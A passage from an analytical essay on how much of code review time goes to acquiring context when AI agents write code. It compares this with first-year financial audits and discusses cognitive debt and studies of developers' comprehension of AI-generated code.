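The most important limitation is that Farrag measured comments rather than reviewing time. A maintainer who remembers a helper function can mention it in ten seconds. A newcomer might spend 20 minutes looking for one, find nothing and write nothing. The newcomer has a much larger C, but only the maintainer's comment appears in the data. The share of such comments and the time spent reviewing could therefore each rise without the other.

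The comparison is also between different repositories, not between earlier and later versions of the same one. When Farrag looked at individual repositories as they grew, the odds ratio for agents' pull requests was much higher, at 3.73. But the interval was wide, from 1.53 to 9.09, and other things about those projects were changing over the same months.

### How people understand systems they can't read

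Experienced developers must leave most of a large system unread when they review it, because nobody could read all of it first. For *Understanding Large-Scale Software Systems*, Levy and Feitelson interviewed 11 experienced developers, architects, managers and entrepreneurs about what it means to understand a whole system, and later checked the findings with a survey.

They concluded that understanding a system is a different activity from understanding code, and that people can't know a large system as thoroughly as they know a single function. Their interviewees thought about a system in terms of its structure and its flows. The structure is the components, the connections between them and the reasons for that arrangement. A flow is a path through the system, such as the steps between a customer's click and a new entry in the database. People treated most components as black boxes, knowing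 what each one did but not how, and looked inside only when a task required it.

A hierarchical structure could explain why the context a reviewer needs would grow more slowly than the code. Suppose a system has ten subsystems, each with ten packages, and each package has ten files. A reviewer who works down from an overview to the right file chooses among ten parts three times, so they consider 30 parts instead of 1,000 files. If the system grows to 10,000 files and gains one more level, they consider 40 parts. The number of parts they consider grows with the logarithm of the system's size. Real systems are less tidy, and a reviewer who misunderstands a part they treat as a black box may approve a harmful change.

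Levy and Feitelson mention an engineer named Kulkarni who had to understand a 500,000-line system to reuse it, and found that about 25,000 lines, or 5%, were critical to understanding the whole. Reading those lines carefully would still take days, which is far too long for one pull request but perhaps worthwhile for somebody who will review the project for years.

Learning the reasons behind a design doesn't obviously take longer in a larger codebase. A small, old payroll system may have more unwritten reasons behind it than a large, new one.

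Flows are harder to fit into this account because they cross component boundaries. To judge the change to the shop's shared date function, a reviewer may have to follow several flows that pass through it, including their steps in other modules. The work depends on the change's footprint, in this case the number of flows it affects. Line count doesn't measure this, because the change is ten lines long however many flows it affects.

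### Does size predict how much attention a pull request gets?

If total codebase size strongly affected reviewing, we might expect agents' pull requests to take longer in larger repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) tested something close to this with a statistical model of how long agents' pull requests stay open. After allowing for the pull request, the agent and the repository's popularity, language and activity, differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation. Adding codebase size and age to the model explained less than 1% of those remaining differences.

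Which project receives the change matters a great deal, but apparently not because of the project's size. The evidence on size is weaker than it looks, because larger repositories also tend to be more popular, and Russo controlled for popularity, which may have removed part of any effect of size. Russo also measured calendar time, most of which may be waiting. Of the merged pull requests in the dataset, 58% were merged within six minutes, which leaves little time for acquiring context in any codebase.

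Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) tried to predict review effort from the change itself in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and measured effort as the number of reviews and comments each one received. Effort had a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the change. They also trained models to predict, when an agent submits a pull request, whether it will be among the fifth requiring the most effort.

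The researchers measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen high-effort pull request above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 50%. A model that used only the number of changed lines scored 93% on later pull requests, but only 65% on repositories that were not in its training data. A fuller model, which also used information such as the number and types of files, scored 83% on such repositories. The number of lines is evidently a poor guide to effort in an unfamiliar project, and it helps to know which files the lines are in.

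Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, had less success predicting effort. The text of the pull request, the size and spread of the change, and facts about the repository such as its popularity and main language explained 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. The number of lines and files was more closely related to effort than to whether maintainers accepted the change. Pansuriya and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variation depends on things their data didn't include, such as whether a reviewer is free and how a team works.

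These results favour footprint over total size, but all three studies used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, so they don't confirm one another independently. Farrag also drew repositories from it. None of the studies recorded reading time, and they can't separate context from checking. If a change twice as large doubles both C and V, the review takes twice as long, but context's share of it stays the same.

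Older research on human-written code also found that large changes are harder to review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises studies in which large changes took longer to get through review and reviewers found fewer of their defects. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. These problems could come from missing context, but tired reviewers would produce the same pattern.

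### Agents are making changes larger

If C depends on the footprint, recent trends at large companies are a concern. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report that the average change submitted by a person at Meta contained 105.9% more lines of code than a year earlier. Each developer also submitted 51% more changes a month, and the company attributes over 80% of that increase to AI agents. If both figures cover the same changes, the number of lines each developer submits a month has roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 = 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

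Meta keeps its code in a shared repository too large for any reviewer to know in full. If C were proportional to total size, reviewing even small changes there would have become impossible long ago. Meta instead describes a problem of volume, with thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups.

We can't conclude that C has doubled just because the average change has doubled in size. A 2,000-line change that renames one function everywhere requires little context, because a reviewer only has to understand the renaming. For some mechanical changes at Meta, engineers can approve a tool's fixed rewriting rules once, and the resulting changes then go in without individual review. A ten-line change to login rules could take much longer to understand than the 2,000-line renaming.

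Agents may also produce more lines for the same job, such as by writing a new function when the project already has a suitable one. In Murphy-Hill's survey, 27% of developers said they encountered missed opportunities to reuse code in at least about half of reviews. The extra lines take time to check, and somebody has to know the codebase well enough to notice they are unnecessary. The codebase's total size may matter more for this kind of knowledge than for any other, because a reusable function could be anywhere in the project.

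Meta has responded by reserving human review for riskier changes. Its automated system, RADAR, selects changes with low predicted risk, and has reviewed more than 535,000 and merged more than 331,000 of them. The changes left for people are probably harder than average, so reviewers may now spend more time on context per review, even if the company saves time overall.

### The likeliest growth curve

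The evidence best fits a C that rises mainly with the change's footprint and only slowly with the project's total size, perhaps levelling off in large projects. If we use Farrag's 1.35 as a rough guide to the effect of size, a change that required 30 minutes of context in a project of 1,000 files would require about 40 in a project of 10,000, not the 300 that proportional growth would imply. This estimate is crude because it applies a figure for the odds of a comment to minutes, and the true effect of size could be zero.

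Reviewers probably also need a fixed amount of time to get oriented, since METR's outsiders needed a similar amount of extra time on shorter and longer fixes. On a small change, this could be most of C. Asking agents for smaller changes would then save less time than the footprint hypothesis suggests if each change went to a different outsider, because every reviewer would have to get oriented.

A large project can still be harder to learn than a small one. A person who has to be ready to review any change needs to know all the main parts, and a larger project has more of them. This may be why newcomers take longer to settle into large projects, even if a single review takes little more effort there.

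The main gap in the evidence is that nobody has measured the footprint properly. The models of review effort count the lines and files that a change alters, but not the parts of the project that depend on them. Such a model would give almost the same estimate for the two ten-line changes to the online shop, although one alters code with a single caller and the other alters code with 140.

No one has timed reviewers while varying a change's footprint and the codebase's total size separately. An experiment could take projects of about 300, 3,000 and 30,000 files and choose two changes of equal length from each, one in an isolated module and one in a shared module. Maintainers and equally skilled outsiders would review the changes, and each outsider would see only one per project. If the extra time outsiders needed compared with maintainers on the isolated changes stayed the same as projects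 got larger, total size would matter little. If it rose, outsiders would be spending that time on something the change doesn't touch, and screen recordings could show what.

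## What do first-year audits show about the cost of learning a client?

METR's reviewers spent only minutes on each submission, and none of the evidence so far compares outsiders with insiders on a review that takes weeks. Financial audits allow that comparison. Accountants from an outside firm check a company's yearly accounts and give an opinion on whether they are fair. They have to judge many months of work by the company's staff without having taken part in it. Audit firms record their hours, and companies sometimes change auditors, so researchers can compare the time a firm spends on a new client with the time it spends on one it knows.

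### What a new auditor has to learn and redo

In 2002 the US Congress considered requiring public companies to change audit firms at regular intervals, and asked for a study of the likely effects. The US General Accounting Office (GAO) surveyed the larger audit firms and a sample of the Fortune 1000, the biggest American companies by revenue, and published the results in *Public Accounting Firms* (2003). About 95% of the audit firms said that knowing a client's operations, systems and reporting practices was of great or very great importance for finding serious errors.

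This knowledge of the client is context in the same sense as for code. A new auditor of an online shop has to learn whether the shop counts a sale when the customer pays or when the parcel leaves, and which system records returns. Knowing the accounting rules is a general skill that the auditor already has.

A new auditor also has to check the opening balances, the figures carried over from last year's accounts. International Standard on Auditing 510 requires evidence that they contain no errors that would seriously distort this year's results. Suppose the shop began the year with $5 million of stock, bought $20 million more and ended with $4 million. The goods it sold then cost $21 million. If the opening stock was really worth $4 million, the goods sold cost only $20 million, and the accounts understate this year's profit by $1 million. An auditor who has stayed with the shop checked the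 $5 million a year ago, when it was the closing figure. A new auditor can review the previous auditor's working papers, which record what that firm tested and found, or run its own tests.

Much of this work is checking rather than context acquisition, so both parts of T = C + V rise in the first year. An auditor who takes over partway through a year may also have to repeat the previous firm's tests. The extra hours in a first-year audit therefore include more than C. In software, new reviewers rarely have to re-examine code that was added before they arrived.

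The audit firms in GAO's survey generally valued access to the previous team and its papers more than extra testing. Nearly all thought the auditing standards of the time already allowed such access. Tapestry Networks' *Audit firm retendering and rotation* recommends an overlap between the outgoing and incoming firms for the same reason.

### Why fees hide the cost

Many studies find that companies pay less in a new auditor's first year, so the change in fees is a poor measure of what it costs the auditor to learn the client. The usual explanation goes back to *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (DeAngelo, 1981). A new auditor has start-up costs, and the company has its own costs when it switches, so the current auditor can charge somewhat more than an audit costs without losing the client to a rival. Firms competing for a new client are also competing for those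 later profits, so they may offer a first-year fee below their cost, a practice known as low-balling.

Suppose an audit takes 1,000 hours for a firm that knows the client and 1,200 for one that doesn't, at $100 an hour. Changing auditors costs the client another $10,000 of its own staff's time. A firm that expects to stay for five years could charge these fees:

| | First year | Each later year |
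|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Cost to the audit firm | $120,000 | $100,000 |
| Fee | $92,000 | $107,000 |

Over the five years, the firm's costs and fees each total $520,000. After the first year, a rival would need at least $420,000 to cover its costs for the remaining four, and switching would bring the client's bill to $430,000. The client stays because staying costs $428,000. Someone who saw only the fees would conclude that a new auditor was 14% cheaper in the first year, although the work took 20% longer.

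The learning cost can also be invisible in the fees when the firm gives no discount. If switching cost the client nothing, the firm could charge a flat $104,000 every year, and the fees would not show the extra 200 hours. GAO's survey suggests that real firms do something like this. About 85% of the audit firms said they were more likely to absorb the higher first-year costs than to pass them on, and several said they recovered the money over the years they kept the client.

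American fee data have another fault. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019) found, in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, that a company that changes auditors partway through a year has to disclose only what it paid the new one, and that fee often covers only part of the year's work. When the researchers corrected for this in a sample with 3,102 first-year audits, the discount vanished, and the average company paid more in the year of the change. This weakens the American evidence for low-balling. It also leaves researchers disagreeing about whether first-year fees even go up or down, so hours are a much better guide.

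### How many extra hours?

The most detailed American figures come from confidential records of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses these records to study 3,333 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, including 431 changes of firm. Its model implies that a new firm worked about 9% more hours in its first year than an existing firm whose lead partner had just changed. A change of partner alone adds about 2%, so a new firm worked roughly 11% more hours than an existing firm that kept its partner.

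The median audit in the data took 6,530 hours, and 11% of that is about 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work for one person. The learning continues after the first year. If the extra hours decline steadily, as in the model, the 9% falls to about 2% by the fifth year, and the extra work over the five years totals 28% of one annual audit.

Some of those hours probably had nothing to do with learning the client. Companies that change auditors by choice are often in difficulty, and the outgoing firm had already worked about 8% more hours than normal in its last year. The new firm may have spent part of its time on the same problems. But if a new firm arrives too late to do some of the year's quarterly reviews, its recorded hours, like its fee, are too low.

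Italy is a cleaner test because its law has required companies to change auditors since 1975, whether or not anything is wrong. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming auditors worked 17% more hours than normal in the first year and charged 16% less, so their income per hour was about 28% below normal. Later fees were higher than normal and more than made up for the discount, which is broadly consistent with DeAngelo's argument.

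The estimates in GAO's survey are higher. Audit firms most often estimated that a first-year audit costs 21% to 39% more than a repeat audit. These are opinions rather than records, and they come from firms that stood to lose long-standing clients if Congress required rotation. Nearly all of the firms thought rotation would cost more than it was worth. They may have exaggerated, though a first-year audit could also cost more per hour if senior staff do more of the work.

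GAO also asked about the client's side, which hours recorded by auditors leave out. Companies expected to spend an extra 11% to 39% of the first-year fee on helping a new auditor understand their operations, systems and reporting. If we assume that the fee covers the audit firm's costs, as GAO did, we can add the two together:

- low estimate: 1.21 × 1.11 = 1.34
- high estimate: 1.39 × 1.39 = 1.93

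Counting both the auditor's and the company's costs, a first-year audit would cost 34% to 93% more than a repeat one. GAO's total is higher, at 43% to 128%, because it includes the audit firms' marketing and the company's cost of choosing an auditor, which are not costs of learning the client. At the high end, the company spends more on explaining itself to the auditor than the auditor spends on extra work.

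South Korea required companies to rotate their audit firms between 2006 and 2010 and also required them to disclose audit fees and hours. Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014), in *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, found that hours and fees rose after the rule took effect, including at companies that had not been forced to change auditors. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore overstate the cost of learning a client. Fees are also an ambiguous measure of that cost, because companies that had to rotate paid more than similar companies had before the rule, but less than companies that kept their auditor while it was in force.

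### Are first-year audits worse?

The extra hours understate the cost of learning a client if the new auditor does a worse job than the old one would have. About 79% of the audit firms and companies in GAO's survey thought the risk of missing a serious problem was higher in the early years. More than 83% of those with a view said a new auditor needs two to three years or more to become familiar enough with the client to work without extra resources.

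The most direct evidence is a large audit firm's internal grading of its own work, which Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015), in *Audit Firm Tenure, Non-Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality*, analysed. According to a summary in University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long*, the sample was 265 American audits. First-year audits received lower grades even though the auditors put more effort into them than into later ones, and the grades improved soon afterwards. (They fell again after a very long time with the same client, but only for private companies.)

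The regulator's inspections support this. In the data used by Gipper and colleagues, PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency in 34% of the audits they examined. The estimated likelihood of a deficiency is about 14 percentage points higher in an audit firm's first year with a client, and the difference disappears by about the fourth year. However, this part of the analysis compares different companies, and the ones that change auditors may simply be harder to audit.

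Other researchers have judged auditors by the quality of the accounts they approved, which also depends on the company. Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the largest American audit firms, matched by industry and size. Companies that had kept the same auditor for two or three years had lower-quality reports than those that had kept one for four to eight years. Quality was no lower at nine years or more. This fits the estimate that familiarity takes two to three years, although the study's short-tenure group starts in the second year and so doesn't cover the first.

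In Italy, Cameran and colleagues also found lower-quality earnings in the first three years after a change of auditor. But lack of context may not be the reason. Italian auditors could serve up to three three-year terms. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, by Zanella, describes a study in which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found lower quality in both of the first two terms than in the last. They attribute this to auditors being more lenient while they still hope for reappointment. A firm in its fifth year with a client can hardly lack context, so incentives must explain at least some of the pattern.

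The Korean results conflict. Kwon and colleagues found no significant change in audit quality when companies had to change audit firms. They measured quality by how much reported profits depended on unusual accounting judgements rather than on cash received and paid. Choi, Lim and Mali (2017), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Big4 Effect on Audit Quality*, found that quality generally improved the longer an auditor stayed, and attributed this to the auditor's growing knowledge of the client.

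I would give the internal grades the most weight, because they assess the audit itself.

First-year audits suggest that new auditors stop before they know enough about the client, as METR's contractors seem to have done, and that a first-year audit as good as a later one would take more than the 11% or 17% extra hours recorded.

### Why the premium is so much smaller than METR's gaps

The formula 1 − 1/r converts each of these premiums into the share of a newcomer's time or cost that goes into being new:

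| Comparison | Newcomer ÷ insider | Share due to being new |
|---|---|---|
| Audit hours, US | 1.11 | 10% |
| Audit hours, Italy | 1.17 | 15% |
| Audit firms' costs, GAO survey | 1.21 to 1.39 | 17% to 28% |
| The same, with the client's help | 1.34 to 1.93 | 26% to 48% |
| Scoring AI submissions, METR | 2.3 | 56% |
| Fixing issues, METR | 10 | 90% |

The audit figures are all below half. If reviewing long agent work were like auditing, the claim that outsiders spend most of their time on context would be false.

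Part of the difference is that companies are more alike than codebases. They follow common accounting rules, so an auditor new to a company still knows that its accounts will include stock, debts and wages, and roughly how each should behave. Audit firms can also staff a new engagement with people who know the industry, so an auditor moving from one supermarket chain to another starts with a good idea of what can go wrong.

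The client's finance staff can also explain why they treated a sale in a certain way, and GAO's figures suggest that they spend a lot of time doing so. METR's contractors, by contrast, had an issue description and a repository. Some of an auditor's learning also takes place before the first year begins. Gipper and colleagues found signs that at large clients, incoming partners "shadow" outgoing ones, and that the incoming partners' own hours then don't rise. These handovers take place within a firm, where they are easiest to arrange.

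The length of the work matters at least as much. A new auditor's 700 extra hours are far more than the 4.5 extra minutes METR's contractors needed per submission, but they are a small share of an audit because the checking takes thousands of hours. If a long piece of agent work takes two days to check, C could be large and most of the review time could still go to checking.

The formula probably understates the time auditors spend on context, though, because even an auditor who knows the company has to catch up on each year's changes. Suppose an insider spends 10 of every 100 hours catching up. If the checking takes both auditors equally long, a newcomer who takes 117 hours spends 27 of them on context, or 23% instead of 15%. For context to take half of the newcomer's time, the insider would have to spend more than 40 of the 100 hours catching up.

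### Where the comparison with agents fails

Auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors and can tolerate small ones. Code reviewers often can't ignore small errors, because one deleted line may stop a program from working. An auditor can therefore learn a client in less detail than a code reviewer needs to learn a program.

An audit also covers a whole year at once, while an agent's pull requests arrive separately, so giving each one to a different outsider is like changing auditors every week. In GAO's survey, Fortune 1000 companies had kept the same audit firm for 22 years on average. If learning a client costs 30% of one annual audit, that cost spread over 22 years adds less than 1.5% to each year's audit.

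Auditors who expect to keep a client have a reason to learn about it. European rules now require companies to change both the audit firm and the partner in charge periodically. Pettinicchio (2020) points out in *Empirical evidence* that this could weaken auditors' incentive to learn about a particular client. A contractor who will review one pull request has almost no such incentive.

The cost of review also matters less to an audited company than to someone using agents to write code. At the larger companies GAO examined, audit fees averaged 0.04% of operating costs, so even doubling them would hardly be noticeable. Agents write code so cheaply that reviewing it can cost more.

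Finally, a new reviewer of an agent's work has much less support than a new auditor. A company has finance staff who prepared the accounts and answer for them, whereas the person who started an agent may not know why it wrote what it did. The previous auditor also leaves working papers, while a previous code reviewer usually leaves some comments and an approval, with no record of which other files they read or what they concluded about them. Teams could keep such a record, and the audit firms' preference for the old team's papers over extra testing suggests the next reviewer would find it useful.

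## What happens to human familiarity when agents write most of the code?

A previous reviewer's notes would help the next one, but they can't include everything the previous reviewer knew. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that a program exists partly in the minds of the people who build it. Until recently, people gained most of that knowledge by writing code. METR's maintainers could score a submission in 3.5 minutes because they had worked on the repository for so long. If agents write most of a project's code, fewer people will know it that well, and insiders may start to review it much as outsiders would.

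### What a program's documents leave out

Naur says that programmers hold a "theory" of their program, the knowledge that lets them work on it well, explain it and answer questions about it. They can say which part of the real world each piece of code deals with and why the code is the way it is, and they can see how a new requirement would fit the existing design.

Naur's main example involves a review. One group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language. They had the full code with notes and a lot of written discussion of the design, and they could ask the original group for advice. Even so, several of their major proposals made no use of features that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. These proposals relied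 instead on patches that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing structure.

The patches might well have worked. Naur says there are usually many correct ways to make a change, but only some fit the design, and only people who hold the theory can tell which. A reviewer who relied on tests and documents could easily have approved the patches. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the original group's help. About ten years on, one of the original programmers learned that its structure was still visible but years of additions had made that structure useless.

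Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory has broken up, even if the program still runs. He thought new programmers could never recover the theory from documents alone and would usually do better to throw the code away and solve the problem again. This is probably too strong, since it rests on two cases and a philosophical argument about knowledge. METR's contractors also fixed issues in a repository they had never seen, although slowly. The weaker claim, that documents leave out some of what a reviewer needs, is much easier to accept. It also fits reports from newcomers at IBM, who said they learned the reasons behind a design only when they asked.

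### Losing practice, and losing the author

People forget even the code they wrote themselves. Krüger (2018) and colleagues asked 60 open-source developers from ten GitHub projects how familiar they still were with a particular file, and compared the answers with the record of changes to it. They tested whether familiarity follows a forgetting curve, which psychologists often write as

R = e^(−t/s)

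R is the share of knowledge retained, t is the time since the person last worked on the material, and s is the strength of the memory. If s were 90 days (an invented figure), a developer would retain 72% after a month, 37% after three months and 14% after six. If each edit fully restored the memory, a developer who edited the file monthly would never fall below about 72%.

Developers felt more familiar with a file if they had edited it repeatedly or had written a large share of it. Keeping track of other people's changes apparently mattered less, so reading agents' changes may not build familiarity as well as writing code does. But the developers rated their own familiarity, and people may overestimate how well they know code they wrote.

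Developers lose this practice when an agent makes the edits. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that the difference appears within days. Two days after a programming session, 41% of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the 26 who had worked without it. But the students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, so they may have remembered more only because they had looked at the code for longer. Reviewers don't need to recite lines of code, but if they can't remember any of it, they probably have to read it again.

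The reviewer is also worse off, because there may be no author who remembers making the change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about review, quotes one who says that AI-generated code is harder to review because "you're reconstructing intent". In terms of T = C + V, part of the learning that an author used to do while writing becomes C for the reviewer, and nobody does it if the reviewer doesn't.

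### Cognitive debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) defines cognitive debt, which some researchers call comprehension debt, as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software over time. In practice, it is the gap between what a codebase contains and what its team understands. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that messy or hurried code causes later. A codebase can have very little technical debt and a great deal of cognitive debt if an agent has written tidy code that nobody has read.

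Storey taught a course in which student teams built software products over a semester. By the eighth week, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were meant to work together. They also hadn't written the reasons down, a second problem that Storey calls intent debt. It makes cognitive debt harder to reduce because the team has no record of the reasons to relearn them from.

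One student team is weak evidence, and a hurried team of beginners could have lost track of its design without any AI. Storey also accepts that nobody has ever understood all of a large system. In Storey's account, the gap in understanding can now grow faster and is harder to notice. Storey cites research in which people who accepted AI answers with little scrutiny became more confident even when the answers were wrong. A team that accepted agents' code the same way would overestimate how well it understood that code.

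Cognitive debt also makes the formula 1 − 1/r misleading. Suppose a change takes 20 minutes to check. An outsider needs another 30 minutes for context and a maintainer needs none, so r is 50/20, or 2.5, and the formula correctly gives a context share of 60%. Now suppose the maintainer has been letting agents write the code and needs 25 minutes for context, which brings the maintainer's review to 45 minutes. Then r falls to 1.1 and the formula gives 10%, although the outsider still spends 60% of the time on context. Comparing outsiders with insiders could therefore suggest that reviewers need less time for context, when maintainers need more and outsiders need as much as before.

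### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

The best-known experiment is the randomised trial of 52 mostly junior engineers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which AI saved only about two minutes. All of the engineers used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. The researchers modelled the task on a self-guided tutorial and gave everyone a problem description, starter code and a short explanation of the concepts. One group could also use an AI assistant that could see their code and produce a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and they had known about the quiz in advance.

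The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average, and those who had coded by hand scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what a reviewer does when looking for mistakes in an agent's work. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, suggests that the engineers without AI learned to debug partly because they made more errors and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

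| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
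| Relied on the AI to debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly better than the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three rows averaged about 33%. The participants chose how to work, and those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with, so we can't conclude from these averages that AI does no harm if people ask questions. The 86% figure comes from only two people.

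Other experiments tested people on their own programs rather than on a library. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java themselves and another with an AI chat. The participants didn't know they would be tested on their understanding. The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. On average, people finished the search 20% faster in code they had written and found 11% more of the errors. If "20% faster" means 20% less time, the generated code took 1.25 times as long to search, well below the ratio of 2.3 between METR's contractors and maintainers. However, each task involved only one method, so the search required little context.

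Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, found a larger difference with an agent that edited code directly. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Some students used the agent, while the others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, which is usually considered a large effect.

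The agent showed its users each edit to accept or reject, along with a summary of what it had done. A reviewer gets much the same material in a pull request, but it did not make up for not having written the code. Students who automatically accepted edits understood their code least. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its former users did only slightly better than the other students, even though they started from more complete websites. After adjusting for that head start, the researchers found that the former agent users did worse.

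Not every study finds a loss. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment with 21 participants that found no major difference in understanding between people with and without AI. In another, with 15 participants working on an existing codebase, an AI assistant improved their performance but not their understanding. Those who frequently checked the AI's work understood more. Samples this small could easily miss a real effect, so I still think people usually understand code less well when AI writes it, and that how much less depends heavily on how they work.

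### From half an hour to several years

These tasks lasted less than an hour, so they don't show what happens to a maintainer who has spent five years on a codebase. The trial by Shen and Tamkin is evidence about how well people check code but not about how well they know a project, because knowing Trio is a general skill rather than context.

A maintainer also already knows the main parts of the system and the reasons for them, whereas the engineers in the trial had no prior understanding of Trio to relate the new code to. A maintainer may therefore be able to read an agent's change, see where it belongs and update their knowledge in a few minutes. They could even use the time they save by not typing code to learn parts of the project they had never looked at.

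But small losses could add up. If a maintainer fully understands nine out of ten changes, the changes they don't fully understand will make up a sizeable part of a busy project after a year, and other code will depend on them. The experiments also used models that are now old, and better agents give people fewer reasons to look inside the code. A firm could test this by randomly assigning some modules to agents and the rest to people, then timing the same maintainers as they review changes to both a year later. No published study has followed a team in this way.

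### Authors who can't explain their changes

The best available evidence from ordinary work comes from interviews and a survey by Murphy-Hill and three colleagues. Most of the 24 interviewees had especially heavy review loads. For the survey, the researchers emailed 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on code at the company and received 2,590 usable responses. Only respondents who had worked professionally before AI-assisted coding answered questions about what had changed. Each saw only some of these questions, so a typical result is based on about 300 people.

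Of those asked, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said this happened less often. 42% said they more often spent extra time understanding poorly explained pull requests, compared with 25% who said less often. These percentages are shares of respondents, not hours, so they don't measure how much C has risen. One interviewee described asking authors why they hadn't taken a different approach and being told that the AI had done it that way and they had left it.

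But written descriptions seem to have improved. Only 20% of respondents said descriptions now lacked needed context more often, while 47% said less often. An agent can describe every file it has changed even if the person who submits the change can't answer a question about it. Some interviewees said the generated descriptions often left out why the author had made the change, which is what reviewers most need to know. Respondents were evenly divided on whether missing reasoning from authors made it harder to review effectively.

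When neither the author nor the reviewer knows the code well, they are less able to teach each other. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring than before, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee felt like a mere link between colleagues and their AI models. They described blocking a pull request and receiving a very similar one a month later, because the AI had learned nothing from the first rejection, which a human author would probably have remembered.

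The problem may be worse in open-source projects, where strangers can submit changes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about reviewing AI-authored pull requests, 61% of respondents considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers at least a minor issue, including 26% who called them a major problem. A maintainer who explains the project to a newcomer may gain a future reviewer, but not if the newcomer only passes the comments on to an agent.

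### Does reviewing keep people familiar with the code?

If people stop writing code, reviewing it is the obvious way to keep up with it. This can work, since reviewers at Microsoft made more useful comments on a file after reviewing it a few times. One of Murphy-Hill's interviewees called review their main way of understanding what was happening in the product, so they hesitated to let an agent do it. Another said that people no longer had time to read and learn the code during review.

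In the survey, 43% of respondents agreed that review had become less valuable for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The value of review may still have changed. Some teams may have lost the benefit while others kept it, and people who now write less code may value what they learn from review more. The survey also measured respondents' opinions of review, not how well they knew the code.

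In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a single software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. By April 2026, when the data end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

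Over the study period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review went from 19% to 84%. If we apply these shares to the growth in volume, every 100 pull requests before the change correspond to the following:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
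| With at least one human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore looked at more than twice as many changes as before, and may have seen more new code in total. But the number of changes that no second person looked at rose ninefold. In early 2025, most of these changes at least had a human author who had worked through them. By 2026, an agent had written most of the code, and the developer who submitted it may not have read it closely.

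It's also unclear how much people learned from the reviews they did. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers whose load has doubled probably read less closely than before, especially since the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. Still, a silent approval doesn't prove that a review was careless, because a maintainer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

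When developers adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been chance. This suggests that agents are adding most to the newest code. Maintainers of old code start out knowing it well and forget it slowly, so they may be able to review it well for years. A new service that agents wrote from the start may never have had anyone with a full theory of it, in which case it would be, in Naur's terms, dead when it was released.

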